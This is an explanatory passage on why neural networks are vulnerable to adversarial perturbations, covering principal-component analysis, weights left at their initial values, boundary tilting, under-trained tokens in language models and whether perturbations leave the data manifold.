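The two-pixel images in the first section lost everything that identified the brighter side when they were projected onto their main component. This can happen because PCA never uses the labels, and images of the same class can differ as much as images of different classes. Suppose two equally common classes are centred at $+m$ and $-m$ along some component, and images of each class are normally distributed around their centre with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance along the component is then

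$$\lambda = m^2 + \sigma^2$$

The best classifier that uses only this component checks whether the value is positive, and it is right with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of $m$ to $\sigma$, but PCA ranks components only by their variance, $m^2 + \sigma^2$. PCA would therefore rank a component with $m^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 99$ (variance 100) far above one with $m^2 = 0.36$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.14$ (variance 0.5), even though the first gives 54% accuracy and the second gives 95%.

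Much of the variance in photographs comes from overall brightness and large areas of background. A bird and an aeroplane can both appear against the same blue sky, and the shapes that distinguish them may cover a small part of the picture. Handwritten digits have a blank background, so most of their variance comes from the strokes, which identify the digit.

Balestriero and LeCun's measurements support this explanation. Besides training networks, they computed how well a linear classifier could recover the labels from the $k$ components that best reconstruct the images, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for seven collections:

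- For images without backgrounds, the score was high even when $k$ was only 20% of the input dimension. These collections were also the exception in the training experiments. On all the others, networks did better on the low-variance components than on the high-variance ones.
- CIFAR-100 scored lower than CIFAR-10, especially at small $k$. The photographs are of the same kind but come in a hundred classes instead of ten, and finer distinctions need more directions.
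- For TinyImageNet the score grew only in proportion to $k$, so there was no small set of components that captured most of the label information.

The score assumes a linear classifier, and real networks are not linear, which is why the agreement with the training experiments matters.

Balestriero and LeCun also compared autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input from an internal summary of it. Autoencoders are usually trained to minimize the squared error per pixel, which rewards capturing variance. They trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except that one in each pair also had to predict the image's class from the summary. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet photographs, networks with the same reconstruction error had classification accuracies as far apart as 50% and almost 90%, so the information that made the difference hardly affected reconstruction.

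Ordinary autoencoders eventually learned some of this information. They learned the high-variance components first and the low-variance ones exponentially more slowly, as the formula for quadratic losses in the first section predicts. Bizeul and colleagues used these findings to design a training method, but did not repeat the projection experiments. A common way to train image networks without labels is to hide square patches of a picture and have the network fill them in. Their method hides a random selection of principal components instead, and the resulting networks classified images better on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and three medical collections.

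### Variance in grey levels

Shares of variance are easier to judge when converted into brightness. CIFAR-10's colour values run from 0 to 255 and have a standard deviation of about 63 levels. Variance is the square of that spread, so components with a share $s$ of the variance change a typical value by about $63\sqrt{s}$ levels:

| Components | Share of variance | Typical size per value |
|---|---|---|
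| 1–16 | 72% | 53 levels |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 9 levels |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 1 level |

The usual adversarial limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. That is nearly as much as components 513–3,072 together contribute to a typical photograph, and about nine times as much as the last 1,024 contribute. A network can therefore get 85% of its answers right from a signal that an attacker can almost completely overwrite within this limit. The network has to amplify such a faint signal to use it, which is also why Bhagoji and colleagues' linear classifier needed large weights. Amplifying the signal amplifies the perturbation too.

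Prach and Lampert used much smaller perturbations, with $\epsilon = 0.14$. A classifier can be robust at two images of different classes only if they are at least $2\epsilon = 0.28$ apart. Otherwise some image between them is within $\epsilon$ of both and would need two labels. When only the last 1,024 components are kept, two typical CIFAR-10 photographs are about 0.27 apart. This largely explains why the 1-Lipschitz network had a certified robust accuracy of 0% on these reduced images, even those it was trained on.

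In components 513–3,072, though, two typical photographs are about 2.7 apart, almost ten times the minimum, and the network still reached only 9%. Some pairs will be much closer, since photographs with plain backgrounds and smooth subjects have little fine detail to separate them. Most of the distance between other pairs may come from texture unrelated to the class. Prach and Lampert conclude that no robust classifier can use these components. Their result is good evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks of the type they trained can't, but it doesn't rule out that another classifier could.

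Robust networks lose almost nothing without these components. On test images, the certified robust accuracy was 61% with the first 512 components and 62% with all of them. The 496 components in the middle were the important ones. Without them, it fell to 35%, while the ordinary network still got 86% of its answers right. An ordinary network can make up for the missing middle with faint detail, and a robust one can't. (Prach and Lampert also prove that, in an artificial problem with a similar structure, learning to be robust takes far more data than learning to be accurate.)

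### Retraining and fixed networks

Bhagoji, Prach, Balestriero and their co-authors all trained new classifiers on the projected images. Their results show whether a set of components contains enough information for a network to learn the classes, but not whether a network trained on whole photographs uses that information. Testing that would require giving projected images to a network already trained on whole photographs, without changing its weights.

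Training a new network on reduced images and testing an existing network on them can give opposite results. Suppose the overall brightness of a two-pixel image and the difference between its pixels each identify the class perfectly, and a network trained on whole images relies only on brightness. If only the difference is kept, a new network trained on it will be right every time, while the old one will do no better than chance. An existing network can also fail because the reduced images are unlike its training images, whatever information they retain. For example, a photograph without its first 512 components is close to uniform grey with faint traces of edges. The 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore shows that a classifier can learn from the low-variance components, but not how heavily an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier depends on them.

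Accuracy also depends on whether each image is reduced separately or all images are reduced to the same components. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) reports that a network trained on "rank-5" versions of CIFAR-10 images classified 91.54% of the unreduced test images correctly, only 3.67 points less than a network trained on the originals. This is compatible with the 43% that Prach and Lampert got from 16 principal components, because a rank-5 image keeps many more numbers. It is a sum of five patterns, each the product of one column of values and one row, and every image gets its own five. Specifying a 32×32 grid of rank 5 takes 295 numbers, or 885 for three colour channels, whereas the 16 principal components are the same for every image and leave only 16 numbers. A collection of rank-5 images can also still vary in all 3,072 directions of the input space.

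### Components of a network's internal features

A few principal components can be enough to classify photographs after a trained network has processed them. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) took a network with 92.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and recorded the numbers it computed at each of its eight main stages. They projected these numbers onto the first few principal components and trained simple classifiers on these projections. At the last three stages, classifiers using two or three components, which held only 20–40% of the variance, reached 90% of the full network's accuracy.

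This is probably because training pulls images of the same class together, so that by the later stages each image's features lie close to the average for its class. Ten class averages differ from their common mean in at most nine directions, and ten tight clusters can usually be told apart in fewer. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly found that, in three networks with different designs, reducing the 512 features to between 14 and 16 components changed accuracy by no more than 0.06 points. The pixels of the same photographs can't be reduced this far without losing accuracy, so the low dimension comes from the training and not from the images alone.

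Discarded feature dimensions can still help a classifier, so the 2026 paper's description of them as uninformative noise is too strong as a general rule. In the first half of Harley and colleagues' network, a support vector machine kept improving as they added components, up to the full set. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) gives another counterexample, using 64 features that a pretrained model had computed from satellite images of Maine. A linear classifier separating cropland from other land was 90.2% accurate with two components and 92.3% accurate with all 64. The first 43 components held 99% of the variance, but accuracy still rose slightly as the last ones were added.

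## Weights that training never changes: unused pixels, flat data and unseen tokens

As the first section showed for a linear classifier, gradient descent never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all the training images. The same holds for the first layer of a deep network, and for entries in a language model's vocabulary that never occur in its training text. These weights keep their random starting values, and they affect the output when someone alters an image in a perpendicular direction. Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, so training changes all of a photograph classifier's weights, but some of them extremely slowly.

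### Why the gradient misses some weights

In a fully connected network, every first-layer neuron has one weight for each pixel value. Neuron $i$ computes $a_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $b_i$ is an adjustable constant called the bias, and the later layers receive the image only through these numbers. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta_{i,n}\, x_n$$

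Here $\delta_{i,n}$ is the rate at which the loss on image $n$ changes with $a_i$. It depends on all the later layers, but it is a single number for each image, so the gradient is a weighted sum of the training images. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every training image ($v \cdot x_n = 0$ for all $n$), the gradient has no component along $v$, and training never changes $v \cdot w_i$ from its initial value.

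The argument works for any number of later layers, and for training on random batches of images, with or without momentum. The optimizer Adam is a partial exception because it rescales the step for each weight separately. If every training image is a multiple of (1, 2), the gradient is too, but Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount. The step is therefore roughly a multiple of (1, 1), which has a component perpendicular to the data. Adam still doesn't change a weight whose gradient is always zero.

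A small training set leaves the weights unchanged along some directions, whatever the images look like. A thousand CIFAR-10 photographs span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 input dimensions, so training doesn't change the weights along the remaining 2,072 or more directions perpendicular to those photographs. New photographs will vary along many of these directions.

### Blank pixels in handwritten digits

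MNIST digits are centered in the image, and some pixels near the corners are black (value 0) in every training image. Each of these pixels contributes $\delta_{i,n} \times 0$ to the gradient of its weights, so those weights keep their random initial values. In a network with 64 first-layer neurons, a white dot on such a pixel adds a different random number to each neuron's input.

Preprocessing can change this slightly. Many programs subtract the average brightness, about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, from every pixel. A blank pixel then has the value −0.13 in every image, so training does update its weights. But all the blank pixels have the same value, so a neuron's weights for them all change by the same amount, and the random differences between those weights remain.

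Skycak's *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* describes a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons trained on MNIST. To find each neuron's preferred image, Skycak multiplied the weights along every path from a pixel to the neuron and added up the products. The network classified digits properly, but the preferred images looked like random noise. Skycak then averaged the MNIST images, weighting each one by how strongly it activated the neuron, and got pictures much closer to what he had expected. His explanation is that training makes a neuron respond selectively within the small subspace that digits occupy and hardly changes its response elsewhere. The network will therefore classify a 7 as a 0 if someone overlays the 7 with the noise pattern that most activates a neuron for 0.

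The experiment is informal, and its results have more than one possible explanation. A noisy-looking weight could be left over from random initialization, or training could have produced it to pick up faint detail. Comparing the final weights with the initial ones would distinguish the two, but Skycak reports no such comparison. The averaged pictures are also weak evidence, because almost any weighted average of digits looks somewhat like a digit.

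### A worked example in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose images have 1,000 values, each typically about 1 in size, so an image has length about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Suppose also that all the training images lie in a flat 10-dimensional subspace. A linear classifier computes $w \cdot x$ and outputs "A" if the result is positive and "B" if it is negative. Its starting weights are random with variance 1/1000, so $w$ starts with length about 1.

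Training changes only the part of $w$ inside the 10 data dimensions. This part starts with a length of about $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$. The rest, $w_\perp$, has a length of about $\sqrt{990/1000} = 0.995$ and does not change.

Suppose the trained classifier outputs 2 for some image, which corresponds to a probability of 88% for "A". If an attacker moves the image a distance $s$ opposite to $w_\perp$, the output becomes $2 - 0.995s$. It reaches zero at $s = 2.01$, about 6% of the image's length. The altered image is no closer to any "B" image, because the step is perpendicular to all of them.

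A random step of the same length would typically change the output by only $2.01/31.6$, or about 0.06, so testing the classifier with random noise would not reveal the problem. An attacker who moves only within the data dimensions also needs a much longer step. If the trained part of $w$ has a length of 0.1, the attacker has to move the image by 20.

Longer training would help only a little. Raising the output from 2 to 10 would make the attacker's step five times as long, but the logistic loss at an output of 10 is below 0.00005, so gradient descent can barely reduce the loss by raising the output further.

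### Theorems for two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

The function $\max(0, a)$ is called ReLU, and a neuron is active when its input is positive. The proofs assume that

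- all training data lie exactly in a flat subspace through the origin, with codimension $\ell$;
- each first-layer weight starts as a random number with variance $1/D$;
- training uses gradient descent on the logistic loss and changes only the first layer, while each output weight $u_i$ stays at $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$.

They place no limit on the number of training points or on their arrangement within the subspace.

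The first theorem is about the gradient of the output with respect to the image, which measures how fast the output changes as the image moves. If $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active for an image in the subspace, the part of this gradient perpendicular to the data has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2D}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start. With half of the neurons active and the dimensions of the worked example, the bound is about 0.5. A matching upper bound gives about 1. If the gradient stayed the same along the way, a step of between 2 and 4 would be enough to bring an output of 2 down to zero.

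But the gradient can change along the way, because neurons switch on and off as the image moves. A second theorem deals with this by constructing a perturbation that flips the answer with a probability of at least $1 - 5(me^{-\ell/16} + D^{-1/2})$ over the random start. This is about 84% for the 1,000 dimensions of the worked example and closer to 100% in higher dimensions. To build it, one takes the leftover part of every neuron's weights, adds up those of the neurons with negative output weights, and subtracts the others. The resulting direction is the same for every image in the subspace. An attacker moves one class forwards along it and the other class backwards. The step is no longer than

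$$8\sqrt{2}\; |N(x)| \cdot \frac{m}{k'} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{D}{\ell}}$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other class.

If the fractions $k'/m$ and $\ell/D$ stay fixed as the number of pixels grows, this bound depends only on the network's output, while the length of an image grows as $\sqrt{D}$. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the output for the images nearest the boundary reaches only about $(\log D)^2$ before the slope of the loss becomes so small that training effectively stops. So in very high dimensions, the step is short compared with those images.

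The second theorem, however, proves very little for networks of realistic size. It requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 D)$, which allows at most four hidden neurons with 1,000 dimensions and only about 200 even with 150,528, the number in the ImageNet images of the second section. The bound on the step is also loose. If a quarter of the neurons are active and favour the other class, the bound is about 90 for an output of 2, almost three times the length of a 1,000-value image. Melamed and colleagues call the limit on neurons a technical limitation of their proof, and their experiments support that view.

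In those experiments they trained all the layers with ordinary settings. With seven points on a line in a plane, the boundary between the classes ran close to the points, on both sides of the line, in both a two-layer and a five-layer network. They also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, and then attacked 200 points. The attacks could move a point within the 32 dimensions, perpendicular to them, or in any direction.

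### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

If leftover weights cause the problem, shrinking them should fix it. In the two-layer setting, the upper bound on the perpendicular gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues consider lowering this standard deviation from $1/\sqrt{D}$ to $1/(D\sqrt{2})$, which is about 45 times smaller for 1,000 dimensions. The perpendicular gradient is then at most $1/\sqrt{D}$, or about 0.03. A linear estimate of the step needed to flip an output of 2 rises to more than 60, about twice the length of the image vector.

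L2 regularisation shrinks them during training. It adds $\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, so every step of size $\eta$ multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\rho$ in addition to the usual update. Along the data, the usual update can restore what a weight loses. Perpendicular to the data there is no usual update, so after $T$ steps the leftover weights are

$$w_\perp^{(T)} = (1-\eta\rho)^T\, w_\perp^{(0)}$$

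With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.005$, 61% of the leftover remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. The same regularisation can therefore have little effect in a short training run but remove nearly all of the leftover in a long one.

In the experiments on projected MNIST digits, dividing the first layer's starting weights by a constant made the network harder to fool with perpendicular or unrestricted perturbations. It had almost no effect on perturbations within the 32 data dimensions, as expected if the leftover starting weights cause only the weakness to perpendicular perturbations. However, the projection had made the digits exactly flat, as the theorems assume.

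### Text classifiers

In *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, Melamed and Caruana (2023) used leftover weights to explain a classifier's decisions. A common method uses the gradient to find the words to which the output is most sensitive. If most of that gradient comes from random starting weights, the method will pick out arbitrary words.

Melamed and Caruana trained several networks on the same data from different random starts. The networks should learn similar things along the data, but what remains of their random starting weights should be unrelated. For the two-layer setting, they proved that the perpendicular gradients of two such networks are almost uncorrelated, with a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. They therefore ignored words with unusually large gradients and ranked the others by how well the networks' gradients agreed.

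They tested this on IMDB film reviews, which a network had to classify as positive or negative. Each review was a list of 500 words with 64 numbers per word, or 32,000 dimensions. About 4,000 principal components held 95% of the variance, and 6,000 held nearly all of it. Some of the unused dimensions come from padding in reviews shorter than 500 words. For one hostile review, the ordinary method selected neutral words, while the new method selected words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious PowerShell script, the ordinary method selected routine network settings, while the new one selected the commands that downloaded and ran hidden code. These examples are encouraging, but individual cases don't measure how often the method succeeds.

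### Why photographs don't fit the theorems

Real photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues note that 98 principal components account for 90% of CIFAR-10's variance, but the other components all have some variance too. Training a fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 therefore changes every first-layer weight at least slightly.

Low intrinsic dimension alone doesn't guarantee a direction perpendicular to all the data. The curve in the second section is one-dimensional, but it winds through many dimensions and its points can span the whole space, which leaves no such direction. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem and convolutional networks as a subject for future work.

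Convolutions make exactly unchanged weights even less likely. A typical first-layer filter for colour images covers 3×3 pixels and has 27 weights, which it applies at every position. Its gradient is a weighted sum of all the 3×3 patches in all the images, about 51 million patches for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For part of the filter to stay unchanged, all of those patches would have to be perpendicular to the same direction in 27 dimensions. A pixel that is always blank doesn't keep any weight from changing, because each weight is also applied to other pixels.

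Attackers often fool one network with perturbations they computed on a different one, which is another reason to doubt that leftover weights explain most adversarial perturbations of photographs. Leftover weights differ from one random start to the next, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network should rarely work on another. At least part of the weakness must therefore come from something that networks learn from the data.

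### Slow learning along directions of low variance

Weights that training never changes are the limiting case of the slow learning described in the first section, which occurs along principal components with a small variance $\lambda$. In linear regression with half the average squared error as the loss, the slope of the loss along a component is $\lambda$ times the remaining error in the weight. Each gradient descent step of size $\eta$ therefore multiplies that error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, and $t$ steps multiply it by $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. (The formula in the first section has an exponent of $2t$ because it tracks the squared error.) If $\lambda = 0$, this factor is 1, so the error never changes.

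The variances from the previous section give rough timescales for CIFAR-10. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the total variance is about 188. The table uses the average variance in each group of components and a step size of 0.02.

| Components | Average variance | Steps to halve the error | Error left after 78,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 8.4 | 4 | none |
| 17–512 | 0.098 | 350 | none |
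| 513–3,072 | 0.0015 | 24,000 | 10% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.000037 | 950,000 | 94% |

With 50,000 images in batches of 128, 78,000 steps is about 200 passes through the training set. After such a run, a linear model's weights along the last 1,024 components would be almost exactly where they started. A much larger step size isn't possible, because the error along a component grows when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 2.

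These figures apply to plain gradient descent on a linear model. In practice, networks can learn faint detail faster, because momentum speeds up learning in slow directions and Adam rescales the steps. Prach and Lampert's networks reached 39% accuracy when trained on only the last 1,024 components, but no high-variance component was present to limit the size of the steps. Their result therefore doesn't show how far an ordinary network's weights move along those components when it trains on whole photographs. Comparing the weights before and after training could show this.

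A network can thus be too sensitive along a low-variance direction for opposite reasons. Training may have been too short to remove a random starting weight, or long enough to learn a large weight that amplifies faint detail, as in Bhagoji and colleagues' linear classifiers. Longer training reduces the first problem but can make the second worse.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed geometrically how little accuracy depends on weights that training never changes. If all the training data lie on a sheet of paper, and a wall standing upright on it separates the two classes, the wall can tilt until it is almost flat against the paper and still cross it along the same line. Every data point keeps its class but is now very close to the wall in the direction off the paper.

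For a linear classifier with boundary $w \cdot x + b = 0$, tilting means adding weight along a direction in which the data barely vary. If the variance there is exactly zero, no label changes, however far the boundary tilts short of a right angle. If it is small and the data are normally distributed, tilting from an angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the labels of a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(r\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(r\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

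of the data, where $r$ is the ratio of the standard deviation along the tilt direction to the standard deviation across the original boundary. Tanay and Griffin give the example of $r = 0.001$ and a tilt from 9° to 81°, which changes 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical data point. At 89° it would be more than 50 times closer than at 9°, and still only about 1.8% of the labels would have changed.

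In the 1,000-dimensional example above, the leftover weights have a length of 0.995 and the trained ones about 0.1, so the classifier's boundary is tilted by 84°. The random starting weights create this steep tilt before training begins, and training never corrects it.

Tanay and Griffin had a different cause in mind. They worked with support vector machines, which don't start from random weights, and argued that the boundary tilts when the classifier overfits a few awkward training points. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, tested this on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 strengths of regularisation. They measured robustness by the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative. For two equally large classes with average images $i$ and $j$, this distance is

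$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert j - i \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two averages.

With very strong regularisation, the weight vector lined up with the class averages, which gave the largest distance but many errors. As the regularisation weakened, the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance and fitted the training set better. The error on test images was lowest at an intermediate strength. Some tilt therefore improves accuracy but reduces robustness, and tilt beyond that point makes both worse. How much tilt helps accuracy depends on the data, and it may be a lot for photographs, given how much class information Prach and Lampert found in low-variance components.

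In their 2016 paper, Tanay and Griffin also challenged Goodfellow and colleagues' then standard explanation that a linear model with enough inputs is vulnerable because many tiny changes add up. They argued that the ordinary signal adds up in the same way. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation that fooled them on 99% of test digits grew from a length of 4.6 to 31, roughly in line with the length of the images. It was just as visible at the larger size, so high dimension alone did not make the classifier more fragile.

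In another of their tests, the left half of each image was random noise and the right half was plain black or plain white, depending on the class. The classifier learned weights near zero for the noisy half, and they found no adversarial examples. Gradient descent would also reduce random starting weights for the noisy half, because those weights would add errors to the output. If the left half had been black in every image, the weights would have stayed at their random starting values.

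This analysis covers only linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that the boundaries of ordinary deep networks tilt in the same way and that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt. *The dimpled Manifold Model*, which describes a deep network's boundary as staying close to the data manifold, relates to the question of which way adversarial perturbations point.

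### Tokens that never occur in the training text

Language models provide the clearest real examples of weights that training never changes. A language model is a classifier that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are the words and word fragments in a fixed vocabulary, and a separate program called a tokenizer splits text into them. The model's first layer stores a list of numbers, called an input embedding, for each token.

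Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to giving a linear layer an input with one position per vocabulary entry, where that token's position is 1 and the rest are 0. A token that never occurs in the training text is therefore like a pixel that is black in every image, and its embedding gets no gradient from the data.

Such tokens exist because engineers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text can become a token and then hardly occur in the model's training text. One example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made several models behave strangely.

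*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find these tokens from a model's weights. Many models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so an unseen token's input embedding shrinks towards zero. The embedding's length is then a good sign of how often the token occurred in training. In models without weight decay, an unseen token's embedding stays at its starting value.

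Output weights change even for tokens that never appear in the training data. At every step, training lowers the scores of all tokens other than the correct one, so the output weights of tokens that are never correct all get pushed in much the same direction. Some models use the same weights for input and output, so an unseen token's input embedding also changes, but only as the model learns when not to produce that token. For these models, Land and Bartolo measured how closely each token's weights point in the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused.

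They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens in its vocabulary. They counted a token as confirmed undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1% for every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
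| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |

The figures are probably too low for some models. More than four in five of the tokens tested in Qwen1.5 failed, so more tokens that would fail probably lie just beyond the 2% cutoff. The count also depends on more than the vocabulary, since the two Gemma models share a tokenizer but their counts differ by a factor of four.

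A mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model appears to be a major cause of under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from its own training dataset, has only ten confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178. GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer with different training text and has about three times as many as GPT-2 XL.

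OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token occurred in training. The weight-based measures tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude, so they detect weak training as well as none at all. When Land and Bartolo prompted OLMo with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of them were in the top 2% of the weight-based ranking. Results from GPT-NeoX also confirmed the role of weight decay. Its training code shrinks only the weights in use at each step, and the embeddings of its rare tokens were not close to zero.

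OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced such a token with something unrelated and then failed to distinguish the two, or got stuck repeating themselves.

### Later work on under-trained tokens

More recent papers identify other sources of these tokens. *LiteToken* (2026) describes fragments such as "includ" that are frequent while the tokenizer is being built but become rare once it adds "include" and "including". *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined tokenizers for program code and found under-trained tokens among the first 5,000 merges, including several from a single PHP project, so cutting off the end of the vocabulary would not remove them all. Changing what the tokenizer merges can make such tokens less common. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared 90% of their vocabulary, using models of the same design. The tokenizer that filled the last 10% with multi-word tokens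 had far fewer under-trained tokens than the one that kept adding word fragments.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) cite reports of similar failures in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a "glitch token" if the model failed any of these tasks. This test flagged 22,026 tokens (17%) in Llama-3.1-8B and 29,451 (12%) in Qwen3.8-27B. These numbers can't be compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. A model may have seen a word millions of times and still miscount its letters, so many of the flagged tokens are probably well trained.

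Tang and colleagues also found that many of the failures disappear when the same text is split into different tokens. For example, one model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts. Their program replaces each glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same text, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Across ten models, it repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average without breaking any normal ones.

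If splitting an under-trained token into shorter pieces fixes the error, the fault is in the token's embedding, because the rest of the network can handle the same text when given well-trained embeddings. The 85% figure doesn't show how often a poorly trained embedding is the cause, because splitting any long token also makes it easier to spell and count.

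## Whether adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold

A classifier that keeps some of its initial weights after training can label every image in a flat subspace correctly and still fail just outside it. Many researchers think something similar happens with photographs, even though their manifold is curved and training changes every weight. They think adversarial perturbations work by pushing images off the manifold, where no training example constrains the output. In experiments on artificial images with a known manifold, most small perturbations that caused a network to misclassify an image did leave the manifold, but classifiers can also make errors on it. For photographs, researchers have to approximate the manifold, and their conclusions about whether perturbations leave it depend heavily on the approximation.

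### The codimension argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, put the off-manifold explanation in geometric form. They assume that each class has its own manifold $\mathcal{M}$ and that an attacker can start from any point on it and move a distance of up to $\epsilon$. A robust classifier must therefore be right throughout a tube around the manifold:

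$$\mathcal{M}^{\epsilon} = \{x : \text{distance}(x, \mathcal{M}) \le \epsilon\}$$

The data manifold may have only a few dimensions, but the tube of points around it has as many as the input space, just as the insulation around a thin wire is three-dimensional. The training examples all lie on the manifold, so a classifier can be right everywhere on it and wrong in most of the tube.

The tube also takes far more data to cover than the manifold. For a flat square with sides of length 20, a grid of 225 points puts every part of the square within a distance of 1 of some grid point, however many dimensions the input space has. Covering the tube of radius 1 around the square with balls of radius 1 takes at least the tube's volume divided by a ball's volume. In $D$ dimensions, that is about $64D$ balls, or 191 in 3 dimensions and 32,000 in 502. For a flat manifold with $k$ dimensions, the minimum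 grows roughly as $D^{k/2}$.

A higher codimension also gives an attacker more directions to combine. Suppose a classifier outputs 2 for some image, and the output falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in each of $c$ perpendicular directions off the manifold. Moving equally in all of them lowers the output by $0.1\sqrt{c}$ per unit of distance. The distance needed to bring the output to zero is 20 with one such direction, 2 with 100 and 0.4 with 2,500.

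Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3. They trained networks on 1,000 points from each circle and found that, on average, the networks became steadily easier to fool as they added dimensions in which every point had the value 0. At a codimension of 10, 97% of the perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with about 41% of random directions. At a codimension of 500, 93% were, but this is weak evidence because almost every random direction is that close to perpendicular. A perturbation can leave the manifold without using the added dimensions, because one of the perpendicular directions leads straight to the other circle.

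High codimension doesn't make every classifier fragile. The researchers gave the same perturbed points to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, and it made almost no mistakes. A step of length $s$ into the added dimensions increases the squared distance to every training point by $s^2$, so the closest point, and therefore the label, stays the same. A neural network isn't guaranteed to keep the same label after such a step.

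### Errors on the manifold itself

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for errors that the off-manifold explanation can't account for. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. The network then classified 20 million new points without error.

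The researchers ran an attack that rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This kept the point on its own sphere, so its correct class could not change. The attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points are as typical of the data as any others, because the data cover each sphere evenly. Leaving the manifold therefore can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

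Errors can be this rare and this close because nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere is near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. To keep a set of errors as far as possible from typical points, one would gather them in a cap around a pole, but even a cap with a small share of the area reaches almost to the equator. For a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, this limits the average distance to the nearest error to about

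$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $n = 500$ and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000. Three networks with very different designs all came close to the limit for as long as their error rates were high enough to measure.

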